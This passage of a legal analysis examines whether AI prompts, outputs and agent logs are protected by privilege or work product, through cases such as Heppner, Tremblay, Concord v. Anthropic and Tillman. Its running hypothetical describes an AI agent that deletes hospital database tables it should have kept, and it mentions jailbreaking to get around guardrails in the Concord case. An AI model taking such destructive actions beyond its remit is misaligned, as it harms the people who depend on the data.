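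The work product claim failed because the lawyers had neither requested the documents nor shaped them. They admitted that the documents had affected their strategy afterwards but did not reflect it at the time. (Other judges have protected people who use AI while representing themselves, as in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, from the same month.)

While discussing purpose, Rakoff made a remark that lawyers have quoted ever since. He wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, and he cited *Kovel*. No lawyer had directed Heppner, so Rakoff did not need to decide the question, and he did not say how he would. Even his actual ruling does not bind other judges. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* nonetheless discussed the remark under the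 heading "The Court's Invitation".

No court seems to have taken up this question by the middle of 2026. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a law firm's survey, counted at least eight opinions on AI inputs and outputs in the roughly four months after *Heppner*, the first such opinion. None had gone through an appeal, and none of those it describes applied the Kovel doctrine to AI use directed by a lawyer.

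A lawyer's direction would not be enough by itself to establish privilege. In *Ackert*, the lawyer started the conversations solely to advise his client, and the privilege claim still failed. A court willing to treat Claude as a lawyer's assistant would therefore have to look at what Claude had done with the client's information, as well as who had told the client to use it.

### Tool or outsider?

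Most of the argument over *Heppner* has been about the privacy policy. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner should have lost. They compare him to a defendant who googles "securities fraud defense strategies" and gives his lawyer a printout, and to one who talks his case over with a knowledgeable friend. In their view, privilege covers neither the search results nor the conversation. But they think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer.

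They argue that Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology services have terms similar to Anthropic's. If such terms destroy confidentiality, a client could lose the privilege by drafting a letter to her lawyer in an online word processor. The American Bar Association allows lawyers to send clients' information through outside services if they take reasonable care, and it has extended that guidance to generative AI. New Jersey's highest court held that an employee who used personal email on a work computer kept her privilege despite the employer's monitoring policy. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms of service did not end a user's expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. Curl and Kshirsagar want judges to ask what the client did and why, including whether she prepared the material for her lawyer and took reasonable steps to keep it private.

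They also accuse Rakoff of inconsistency. He treated Claude as software when he explained why nobody could have a professional relationship with it, as a third party when he found that Heppner had shared secrets with it, and as a possible lawyer's agent in his remark about *Kovel*. The choice between these descriptions has consequences:

| If a court treats the AI system as | A lawyer's letter that the client pastes in | The client's own questions, and the answers |
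|---|---|---|
| A tool, like cloud storage | Stays privileged if the client took reasonable care | Privileged only if the client wrote them in order to consult a lawyer |
| An outsider | Probably loses its privilege | Not privileged |
| The lawyer's assistant | Stays privileged | Privileged if they help the lawyer to give legal advice |

Rakoff considered the comparison with word processors and answered that using one does not make anything privileged. That is true, but it does not explain why using one should remove an existing privilege.

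The tool view may help Heppner more than Curl and Kshirsagar allow. Rakoff distinguished the 31 documents from confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. If Claude is no more a third party than a legal pad is, that distinction fails. The case would then depend on whether Heppner wrote his prompts to consult his lawyers, the question Rakoff found closest. Curl and Kshirsagar think that a legal pad seized from Heppner's desk would probably have been unprotected as well. If they are wrong, the ruling did depend on the privacy policy.

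*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends Rakoff against an article by Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company that serves courts. McCormack and Klapper had argued that telling an outsider a secret destroys privilege because the outsider might testify about it, have to hand it over, or choose to reveal it. They said that typing into Claude is not disclosure because Claude cannot testify or decide to betray a confidence.

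Langan and colleagues replied that a model can reveal information without deciding to. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs unless they opted out, and researchers have induced language models to reproduce parts of their training data. In one experiment from January 2026, researchers extracted substantial portions of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other commercial models. A distinctive sentence that one client typed might therefore appear in an answer to a stranger. Langan and colleagues concede that the risk may be very small, but they do not think anyone can call it zero. They add that some systems now remember earlier conversations, which makes them less like a storage service and more like a person who could be made to repeat what he heard.

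The training argument is the better of the two, though extracting a famous book from a model is quite different from extracting a sentence that one person typed once. The argument from memory would also remove privilege from email. Courts can order an AI provider to hand over stored conversations, as happened with OpenAI's 20 million ChatGPT logs, but they can also order an email provider to hand over messages, and clients still keep their privilege when they email their lawyers. A New York trial judge drew a similar comparison in June 2026, when she blocked a subpoena for a man's ChatGPT account. She likened AI use to cloud storage and found it reasonable to expect some privacy in it, according to *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), although the protection at issue was work product rather than privilege.

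If a chatbot differs from a cloud drive because it trains on what users enter, a contract can remove most of the difference. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) quote a court-ordered clause that shows what such a contract might contain. The clause lets a party put an opponent's confidential material into an AI system only if the provider has promised not to store or use inputs to train or improve its model. The provider must also promise to delete the material on request and to disclose it only where delivering the service requires it. Any subcontractor who receives the material must accept obligations at least as strict. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), a federal court in Colorado adopted similar limits and warned a man representing himself that they ruled out mainstream tools such as the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

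Clauses like these protect an opponent's secrets, and a judge deciding a privilege claim need not adopt the same standard. But a company whose contract met that standard would have a good answer to Rakoff's confidentiality ground. His other grounds would still stand, since a better contract does not make Claude a lawyer. Not everyone can get such a contract, either. Curl and Kshirsagar point out that a client with money can hire a human interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour, or a forensic accountant at $300 to $500, and keep the privilege. A client who uses a cheap chatbot for the same purpose may lose it because of terms she never read.

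### Access to a folder

Heppner typed his secrets into a chat window, but an AI agent may have standing permission to open files, and it may be unclear whether the person who gave that permission has disclosed anything. On 2 December 2026, Jennifer Wieland, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, ruled on such a dispute in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the ruling.

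Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, had received Airbnb's marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report under a protective order. Before submitting any of this material to an AI tool, he had to certify in writing that he could delete it from the tool, that unauthorized people could not reach it, and that the environment was secure. He gave no certificate, and he kept the files on his hard drive in a folder he had opened to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for work on the case. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded," but acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report.

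Wieland held that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. Tillman had proposed a narrower definition, under which a program would have to select, retrieve, index or review a file on purpose. Wieland said his conduct met that definition too, because the program had reviewed Airbnb's documents. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files out of its reach and made him pay Airbnb's expenses for briefing the motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman also admitted that he, like most customers, could not vouch for what the provider kept in its own storage and backups.

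The ruling interprets one word in a protective order, and Wieland did not decide any question of privilege. It matters here because a company might make Tillman's argument about its own files. Suppose the agent that runs the hospital's schedule can also read the company's shared drive, which contains record E, counsel's memo to the directors. Although nobody pasted the memo into anything, the patient could cite *Tillman* to argue that the company had given it to the AI provider and so had lost attorney-client privilege.

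Her argument would be strongest if the agent had opened the memo and sent its text to the provider's servers under ordinary consumer terms. If the agent could have opened the memo but never did, she would be asking a judge to treat access alone as disclosure. *Tillman* does not extend to that situation, because the program there had read the files. Even if her argument succeeded, she might not get the memo, which would probably still be protected as opinion work product. The log would show which files the agent had opened, so the company might need record A to defend its claim over record E.

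### Testing the analogy on an agent

Suppose that after the deletion the company's outside law firm sets up its own AI agent, under a contract that forbids training and disclosure. Whether the Kovel doctrine covers the agent then depends mainly on what the agent does, rather than on confidentiality.

The lawyers might start by giving the AI system the company's run log and asking for an explanation in plain English. This is close to interpretation, because the client has supplied information that its lawyers cannot read but must understand before they can advise. The log has 40,000 events in a technical format, so the lawyers could plausibly meet Lynch's demand that the help be more than convenient, though a judge might ask why one of the company's engineers could not have explained the log. If the claim succeeded, privilege would cover the explanation but not the log itself.

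If the lawyers then tell the agent to find out why the deletion happened, it may search public bug reports, question the database supplier's support service and run tests. The results are facts that the company did not have, so the lawyers are in the same position as Meyers when he asked the banker about the deal. They may have a claim to work product protection, but *Ackert* is a serious obstacle to attorney-client privilege. If the agent goes on to rewrite the faulty permission settings, it is doing engineering work, just as some of Kovel's work might have been plain accounting.

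One answer can combine these functions. The agent might report that event 31,207 gave it permission to delete tables, and that this version of the database software has a known fault that skips the usual warning. The first point interprets the client's record, and the second adds outside information. A language model always draws on what it learned in training, but that should not defeat privilege, since Friendly's interpreter could also draw on his own knowledge. General knowledge that makes the client's information intelligible is closer to the interpreter's knowledge than new facts about the incident are. A judge might still have to go through a long report line by line to separate the two.

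On this reasoning, the company should not be able to use *Kovel* to withhold the log in the billing dispute. The lawyer had sent the agent to collect data from the hospital's database, and it was not helping her understand anything the company had told her. The patient would therefore still have a chance of obtaining the commands that copied and deleted the tables.

Supervision is the hardest part of the analogy. Lynch noted that a lawyer's agents typically work under the lawyer's supervision, and no lawyer can watch an AI agent take 40,000 steps. But Friendly did not require the lawyer to watch. He would have let an interpreter interview the client alone, and he saw no reason to make a lawyer sit through an accountant's tedious preliminary questions. A lawyer who gives an AI agent a task and reads its report has arguably done as much as one who sent a client to talk to the interpreter or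 accountant alone.

But an interpreter's job stays the same from one sentence to the next, while an agent chooses which files to open and which commands to run. In the billing dispute, it chose to remove the original tables to make room. If "directing" the agent means setting the purpose of the work, the lawyer directed all 40,000 steps, but if it means knowing what kinds of action the agent would take and approving them, she may have directed very few. Neither *Kovel* nor *Heppner* settles which meaning applies. The broader one fits Friendly's reasoning better, since he was mainly concerned with why the client was talking to the helper. Even so, it helps the company less than it might seem to, because a command to delete a table does not convey a client's confidence to a lawyer, whoever directed it.

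The broader meaning would also be easy to abuse. A company could add a line to every agent's standing instructions saying that it works for the general counsel. Friendly warned about the same tactic when he described law firms with scientists on the payroll. Judges would need evidence of what the agent was actually for, and they may have better evidence than the First Circuit had about Ernst & Young, because a log records the instruction, the time and each step that followed. Friendly held that a witness who claims privilege must tell the judge the circumstances needed to rule on the claim. To prove that the agent was helping with legal advice, the company might therefore have to show a judge the log it wanted to withhold.

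### A special privilege for conversations with AI

The Kovel doctrine only helps people who have a lawyer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has urged lawmakers to go further and, in Curl and Kshirsagar's description, write into law something like the attorney-client relationship for people and AI systems. The argument for this is that many people now take their legal problems to a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they may tell it things that richer people can tell a lawyer in confidence.

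In a 2025 essay that Rakoff quoted, *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins argued that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer is licensed, owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them, and nothing comparable exists between a user and Claude. This is a strong objection to a standalone AI privilege, but a weaker one to extending the Kovel doctrine to AI. An interpreter whom a client brings to a meeting may have no license and owe no professional duties, yet Friendly covered the interpreter because the relationship that mattered was between the client and the lawyer.

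Accidents are another reason to be cautious about creating a new privilege for conversations with AI systems. Suppose a hospital employee asks an agent to tidy up the scheduling database, and the agent deletes data it should have kept. If the privilege covered all such conversations, the company or the hospital could try to withhold the employee's request and perhaps the agent's reply, although both are ordinary business records today. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only requests for legal advice. They would still have to decide whether the privilege applies when someone asks an agent if she may lawfully delete old patient records, and the agent says yes and deletes them.

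## Are prompts and outputs made for a legal dispute protected?

Lawyers who cannot bring an AI system within the Kovel doctrine may still be able to withhold their exchanges with it as work product. The argument for withholding Record B, the reruns of the hospital failure, depends almost entirely on this protection.

Suppose the lawyers' first prompt repeats exactly what a hospital employee typed on the day of the deletion. The second replaces "clean up" with "archive". The third restores the original wording, but the lawyers have removed the permission an engineer gave the agent in March to delete tables. Anyone reading the prompts in order could tell that the lawyers are deciding whether to blame the employee's vague request or the engineer's change. The prompts reveal a lawyer's thinking, much as Thomas's choice of questions did in *Upjohn*, so they are strong candidates for opinion work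 product.

An output such as "14 tables deleted" looks more like an engineer's measurement of a boiler. If outputs are only factual work product, the patient can obtain them by showing substantial need. But outputs are hard to separate from prompts, because an output often repeats or paraphrases the prompt and means little to someone who doesn't know what the agent was told to do.

### The authors who tested ChatGPT

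*Tremblay v. OpenAI* seems to be the first case in which judges ruled on this question. A group of authors accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their books without permission. Before suing, their side asked ChatGPT to summarize the books, and they attached some accurate summaries to their complaint. OpenAI asked for all the other tests, including the failures, along with the testers' account details and any documents about how they ran the tests. The authors offered only the full conversations behind the examples in the complaint.

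In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Illman ordered the authors to produce everything. According to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024), he considered the account settings and failed tests "more in the nature of bare facts", and thought the authors were exaggerating how much these would reveal about their lawyers' analysis. In any case, he held, the authors had waived protection for the rest of the tests by including a selection in their complaint. OpenAI needed the failed tests to understand the successful ones. Without the settings and exact wording, it could not reproduce the results by questioning ChatGPT itself.

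District Judge Martínez-Olguín overturned the order that August. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because lawyers had crafted them and they contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) explains that this classification also decided whether the plaintiffs had waived protection. A party that discloses some factual work product may have to disclose the rest on the same subject. It has to disclose opinion work product only if its lawyers' thinking is at issue and the opponent's need is compelling, and OpenAI had shown neither. The plaintiffs still had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results in their complaint, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026).

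This reasoning fits the prompts better than it fits a lawyer's account settings, which reveal little about legal strategy, or the outputs, which ChatGPT wrote. The best argument for protecting a failed output is that it usually reveals the prompt, but that depends on what each output contains, and Martínez-Olguín protected the failed tests as a group. The account details may matter more than they appear to, because the tests ran on OpenAI's own service and the company might have been able to use the testers' names to find the conversations in its records.

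### The publishers who tested Claude

Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. They too relied on tests of the model. By May 2025 they had handed over about 4,659 prompts with their outputs, which they said were all the ones they had relied on. Anthropic also wanted the prompts and outputs they had not relied on, arguing that the publishers could not claim infringement was easy if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts.

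In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge van Keulen, of the same federal court in northern California, agreed with *Tremblay* that the unused prompts and settings were work product. The publishers had waived some protection by relying on their tests, but she held that a waiver extends only as far as needed to remove the unfair advantage. She refused Anthropic's request because it was not yet clear how the publishers would try to prove that infringement was easy, but she left Anthropic free to make a more specific one.

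It then became clearer that the publishers intended to call an investigator and some of their own people to testify about the guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. These witnesses would say they had gotten lyrics anyway, using prompts that "anyone could do". Van Keulen first ordered the publishers to report how many of their prompts had produced lyrics and how many had failed. She did not let Anthropic ask about the numbers when it questioned witnesses before trial, according to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

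On 18 December 2025 she went further. If a witness was going to say that ordinary prompts defeated the guardrails, Anthropic had to be able to ask what the failed prompts looked like, and whether the investigators had used "jailbreaking", meaning tricks to get around a model's restrictions. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) quote the order at length. It divided the material like this:

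| Material | What the publishers had to give Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Tests that investigators and client witnesses ran after the lawsuit began | Every prompt and output, including failures, even if a lawyer had drafted the prompt |
| Prompts that lawyers wrote but no testifying witness used | Nothing; these stayed protected |
| Unused tests from before the lawsuit | Counts of each kind of result, but not the prompts or outputs |
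| The sample of 5 million user conversations that Anthropic had supplied | Counts of each kind of result |

The publishers had to give separate counts of successes, disputed results (such as lyrics that Claude had made up), refusals caused by guardrails, and other non-infringing outputs. Van Keulen said that publishers who gave the court the number of successes also had to let Anthropic see the "denominator", the number of prompts tried. Ten successes from eleven prompts are much stronger evidence than ten from a thousand.

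She treated the earlier tests differently because the publishers planned to use them mainly to show that Claude was easy to use in this way and that Anthropic had infringed willfully. She thought the numbers would be enough for Anthropic to cross-examine on those points. This distinction is rather weak. A high success rate does not show that the prompts were ordinary, and Anthropic might want to see the wording of the earlier prompts for the same reason it wanted to see the later ones.

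For the later tests, who had used a prompt mattered more than who had written it. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'*, Cox and Dabdoub (2026) advise companies to decide before they start testing whether they will ever use the results as evidence, and to keep a complete record if they might.

### People who prepare their own cases

Lawyers were responsible for the protected prompts in *Tremblay* and *Concord*, but many people now use a chatbot to prepare for a lawsuit without a lawyer. The plaintiff in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal case in Michigan, represented herself and used ChatGPT to help draft her documents. The defendants demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools. The court denied the demand in February 2026 and held that her conversations were opinion work product, a protection that a person without a lawyer can claim (*An Overview of GenAI Issues in the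 Courtroom*).

The defendants also argued that she waived protection by sharing her thoughts with ChatGPT. The court disagreed because typing them into ChatGPT neither gave them to an adversary nor made it likely that an adversary would see them. It described AI programs as "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. According to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*, the court also agreed that the defendants' theory would remove protection from almost any document drafted with modern software. Its other reasons for refusing the request were that it was a fishing expedition and out of proportion to the case.

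The next month, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell protected another self-represented plaintiff, in an employment discrimination case in Colorado. She pointed out that people do not give up all privacy by using services such as Gmail, which now handle almost everyone's data. She also thought chatbots differ from search engines because they simulate empathy and invite people to confide in them, so a self-represented person's conversations with one look a lot like the private planning that Rule 26(b)(3) is meant to protect. But Morgan still had to name the AI tool he used (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*). He had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy, and V2X had good reason to want to know where its confidential files might be going.

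A Texas ruling extended protection beyond people who represent themselves. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the plaintiff, a company, withheld ChatGPT conversations that a non-lawyer had prepared for the dispute. Judge Dorfman of the Texas Business Court reviewed them privately (in camera). In June 2026 he held that such conversations can be work product under Texas's rules, and that sharing information with ChatGPT had not waived the protection. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the company still had to produce some pages that did not qualify and disclose any discovery material it had given to ChatGPT. Dorfman ruled in a short entry on the court's record, so other judges have little reasoning to follow.

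An opponent might also try to get the conversations from the AI provider. In the New York case about a man's ChatGPT account, the judge blocked a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI for his prompts, uploaded files and the answers he received (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*).

These results differ from Rakoff's in *Heppner* partly because different rules apply. In civil lawsuits, the wording of Rule 26(b)(3) covers material a party prepares even if no lawyer asked for it. In criminal cases, judges rely largely on the doctrine that grew out of *Hickman*, which Rakoff limited to material that lawyers prepare or request. The federal criminal rules exempt a defendant's own defense papers from discovery, but FBI agents had seized Heppner's documents in a search.

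The difference could matter after an accident. If the AI company's chief executive asked a chatbot how to defend the lawsuits she expected over the deletion, the company would have a good argument for keeping that conversation from the patient. That argument would be weaker if prosecutors opened an investigation and seized her laptop. The company should not rely too heavily on the distinction, though, because the judges in *Warner* and *Morgan* were protecting people who had no lawyer. A judge who shared Rakoff's view of what the protection is for might be less willing to protect an executive with a legal department.

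### Prompts that choose what an expert reads

Experts who testify have less privacy than the lawyers who hire them, because the other side is entitled to test how the experts reached their opinions. In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut applied this principle to AI prompts.

The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, was suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert was Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science. Her research assistant, computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to narrow down a large collection of documents before she finished her analysis. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" to find everything that might be relevant to a particular question.

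Shell asked for the prompts. The foundation replied that Oreskes had used search terms instead of prompts, and that it had already produced them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata*, this failed because Kaurov's own written statement had mentioned "prompts". Suspicion alone would not have been enough to show that the foundation was holding something back. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. He reasoned that the way Oreskes selected documents was part of her method, much like a formula or code, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The two sides had agreed to keep experts' notes and drafts private, but he did not accept that this covered the prompts.

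District Judge Oliver upheld the order in November and added another reason. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) considers this reason the more important development for lawyers hiring experts. Under Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i), an expert's report must state the basis for the expert's opinions, and Oliver held that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of that basis. On this view, the prompts should be disclosed with the report, before the other side asks for them.

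The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply but may not be able to do so fully. It told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and no complete record exists.

The ruling is compatible with *Tremblay*, since a lawyer who uses AI to search documents does not testify about what she found. It gives lawyers a reason to select the expert's documents themselves, but the expert would then have to admit under cross-examination that she had read only what one side's lawyers selected. That could damage her credibility more than disclosing the prompts would.

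### The reruns of the hospital failure (record B)

Suppose the company's lawyers reran the hospital failure 200 times, changing the prompts between runs, and the agent deleted tables in 30 of them. The lawyers did this because they expected lawsuits, so record B is work product. *Tremblay* suggests that the patient won't get the prompts, and probably won't get the outputs, as long as the company uses the results only to prepare its case.

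She can still make the company answer under oath whether the agent can delete a live database when told to clean up. Work product protection does not make a fact secret, and after 30 deletions the company could not honestly deny knowing. She would have more trouble getting the 15% failure rate. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to count their results only because they had already waived some of their protection.

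Now suppose the company tells the court that the deletion was a freak event, and cites 40 reruns in which the agent left the tables alone. The patient can argue that the company has supplied a numerator and owes her the denominator. What else she receives will probably depend on how the company presents the 40 reruns:

- If the lawyers merely describe them in a court filing, she should get those 40 prompts and outputs. She also has a good argument for the total number of reruns and deletions.
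- If an engineer who ran the tests testifies about them, she should get every prompt that engineer used and every result, including the prompts that lawyers wrote.
- If an expert bases an opinion on them, the report should disclose the tests behind it. Under Oliver's reasoning, that would include prompts the expert used to pick out which of the 40,000 log events to study.

A company could exploit the line van Keulen drew. Its lawyers could run the 200 tests themselves, find 40 prompts that never cause a deletion, and give only those to the engineer. The engineer could then truthfully testify that he ran 40 tests and saw no deletions. If the judge looked only at what the witness had used, the lawyers' other 160 tests would stay protected, and the patient would see only the 40 without deletions.

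That would defeat the purpose of the waiver, because she needs the missing tests to evaluate the 40 she has seen. A judge could order the company to disclose the totals for all 200 without revealing the lawyers' prompts, as van Keulen did for the publishers' earlier tests. But the patient's lawyer would first have to find out that the other tests existed, perhaps by asking the engineer where he got the prompts and how they were chosen.

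### Reruns of a retired model

If the company never uses record B as evidence, the patient has to rely on substantial need. She would argue that the company's lawyers tested the version of the agent that failed, and that she can't because the company has since retired it. This resembles the case of the scrapped boiler.

Illman's reasoning in *Tremblay* offers some support, since he thought OpenAI could not reproduce the authors' tests without their settings and wording. But Martínez-Olguín overturned his order, and OpenAI was still running ChatGPT. In both copyright cases, the company that built the model asked for the tests, whereas the patient has never had the model.

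Whether this amounts to substantial need should depend on what "retired" means. If the company has withdrawn the version from customers but kept a copy, her lawyer can ask to have her own expert test it, because the federal rules let parties inspect and test things their opponents hold. The company would probably object that testing would expose trade secrets, and the judge could limit where and how the expert worked. Individual runs would differ from the company's, but a few hundred should produce a similar failure rate. That would be a substantial equivalent, so she would have little claim to record B. The ordinary cost of hiring an expert is unlikely to change this.

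Her claim is much stronger if nobody can run the same version again. The company may have built its agent on another firm's model, which that firm has since deleted. Or the model may still exist, but the failure may have depended on the contents of the scheduling database, which the agent destroyed. If the lawyers ran their tests on a temporary copy and then discarded it, record B may be the only evidence of how often the agent would have failed.

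The company would answer that the run log already shows what happened. That answer works if the parties disagree about which command deleted the tables, but it is weak if they disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the danger, because the log records only one failure. Ordinary testing would probably have caught a fault that appears in 15% of reruns, but the patient cannot prove from a single failure that the fault is that frequent.

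The reason the model is unavailable should matter too. If the company announced the retirement months ahead and the patient's lawyer never asked for access, a judge may decide that the patient could have avoided the problem. If the company already expected her lawsuit when it retired the model and didn't warn her, it created the need itself and would also have to explain why it hadn't preserved a copy.

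Even a strong showing of need would normally get her only the factual part of record B. She should receive the outputs, dates, model version and settings, as well as the first prompt, since it copies a request already in the run log and reveals almost nothing about the lawyers' views. The prompt that changed "clean up" to "archive" is harder to decide on, because the change shows which theory the lawyers were testing, but without it she cannot tell whether the wording caused the deletion. The judge could have the company label that group of reruns "different wording" and give her the results. This would protect the lawyers' exact wording but somewhat limit her expert's analysis.

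## Are safety tests and internal discussions privileged if lawyers ask for them?

The company's lawyers already expected a lawsuit when they reran the hospital failure. But the company ran the safety tests in Record C before the agent had harmed anyone, so it will struggle to show that it expected litigation when it ran them. For those tests, it has to rely mainly on attorney-client privilege, which the patient cannot overcome by showing need.

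The difficulty is that companies test software for several reasons at once. Suppose the general counsel asked for the tests in January, before the agent's launch, to find out whether it might lose hospital records and who would be liable if it did. The safety team gave the agent full permissions on a copy of a hospital database and asked it 50 times to clean up. A product manager then emailed the general counsel and the head of engineering:

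"In 4 of 50 tests, the agent deleted tables it should have kept. Taking away its permission to delete would delay the launch by a month. Should we wait? And would our contract cover us if a hospital lost data?"

The last question asks for legal advice, but most of the email is about a business decision. Federal courts disagree about how to treat such dual-purpose communications.

### One email under three tests

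Harry Barko, a former employee of the defense contractor KBR, sued it in 2005, alleging that it and its subcontractors had defrauded the US government through inflated costs and kickbacks in wartime Iraq. He asked for the files of KBR's internal investigation into the alleged fraud. The trial judge read them privately and ordered KBR to hand them over. The judge thought privilege covered only communications KBR would not have made "but for" its wish for legal advice, and defense regulations and company policy required KBR to investigate anyway.

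Kavanaugh (2014), in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc*, overturned that order for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. He thought the "but for" test would end privilege for internal investigations at every company legally required to have a compliance program. He also thought it could be impossible to identify a single main purpose when a company had two. He asked instead whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the communication. It did not matter that KBR's in-house lawyers had run the investigation without outside counsel, that non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews under the lawyers' direction, or that nobody had told employees the aim was legal advice.

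The Ninth Circuit took a narrower view of privilege in *In re Grand Jury* (2022), first issued in September 2021. A company and a law firm had withheld documents from a grand jury investigating the company's owner. Some mixed legal advice with help preparing tax returns. The trial judge let the firm black out the legal advice but ordered it to produce the passages that were only about preparing returns. The firm refused to produce anything, and the judge held it in contempt.

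On appeal, the company and the firm wanted the Ninth Circuit to apply the looser "because of" test from work product law. The court refused because attorney-client privilege and work product protection serve different purposes. It also feared that a looser test would encourage companies "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision". It adopted the primary purpose test, under which a communication is privileged only if it was made mainly for legal advice. It saw merit in Kavanaugh's version of that test but left open whether to adopt it.

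The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in 2022, then dismissed it in 2023 without deciding it, as MSBA's *U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Case on Attorney-Client Privilege* records. The disagreement therefore remains. For the product manager's email, it matters a good deal:

| Test | What the judge asks | Likely result for the email |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" (rejected in *Kellogg*) | Would the manager have written it without wanting legal advice? | Not privileged, because he needed a decision on the launch anyway |
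| Primary purpose | Was legal advice the main purpose? | Probably not privileged, though the company might black out the question about the contract |
| One of the significant purposes | Was legal advice one of the purposes that mattered? | Probably privileged as a whole |

The Ninth Circuit expected the last two tests to differ only in "truly close cases", such as those where the legal and business purposes were equally important. That may understate the difference, because a legal purpose can be significant even when it is secondary. The manager cared more about the launch date than about the contract, so the two purposes of his email were not equally important, but his legal question was genuine and the answer could have cost the company millions.

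Trial judges outside Washington have sometimes used Kavanaugh's version anyway. A New York judge did so in 2015, in litigation over General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The judge considered it consistent with Second Circuit law, which looks to a communication's "predominant purpose".

### OpenAI's spreadsheet and Slack messages

Authors and publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement sought internal emails, a spreadsheet and Slack messages that the company claimed were privileged. On 1 October 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang rejected most of those claims because the material was not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

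The spreadsheet is the item most like record C. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, OpenAI employees used it to describe and evaluate prompts to a ChatGPT model and the model's answers. OpenAI argued that its in-house lawyers had told staff to work together to make the product's outputs comply with copyright law, and that the entries included requests for legal advice.

Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* explains why the privilege claim failed. The spreadsheet contained no comments from the lawyers and was not labeled privileged or even confidential. Two entries suggested contacting in-house counsel, but Wang did not consider that enough. She held that the spreadsheet was a business document and that the lawyers' help in creating it did not make it privileged.

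This is stricter than *Upjohn* might suggest, since the managers' answers to Upjohn's questionnaire contained no legal advice either. But those managers were answering the general counsel's questions, while OpenAI's staff seemed to have made the spreadsheet for their own use. OpenAI would have had a much better claim if each entry had described a possible infringement and asked a named lawyer about it.

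Wang went through the emails and messages in detail:

| What OpenAI withheld | What Wang decided | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about training ChatGPT models | OpenAI had to reveal one blacked-out passage but could keep another | The first was a general question between non-lawyers, and the second repeated earlier legal advice |
| Slack messages about technical problems and risks in some models | OpenAI had to produce most of them | Employees were neither repeating legal advice nor applying legal principles |
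| Slack messages about model safety and training | OpenAI had to produce most of them | Employees discussed ignoring legal advice without saying what it was, and asked whether lawyers had answered a question without saying what it was |
| A Slack channel set up at the general counsel's direction for legal advice | Some messages stayed privileged, but several did not | Each message had to request or provide legal advice, whatever the purpose of the channel |
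| A Slack channel about deleting Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books | OpenAI had to produce the bulk of the messages | Almost none asked for legal advice, and no lawyer gave any |

Two passages in the Slack discussions of risk, safety and training stayed redacted because they recorded advice from OpenAI's lawyers. Favro points out that Wang did not exclude technical subjects from the privilege, so a lawyer's advice on the risks of a model still counts as legal advice.

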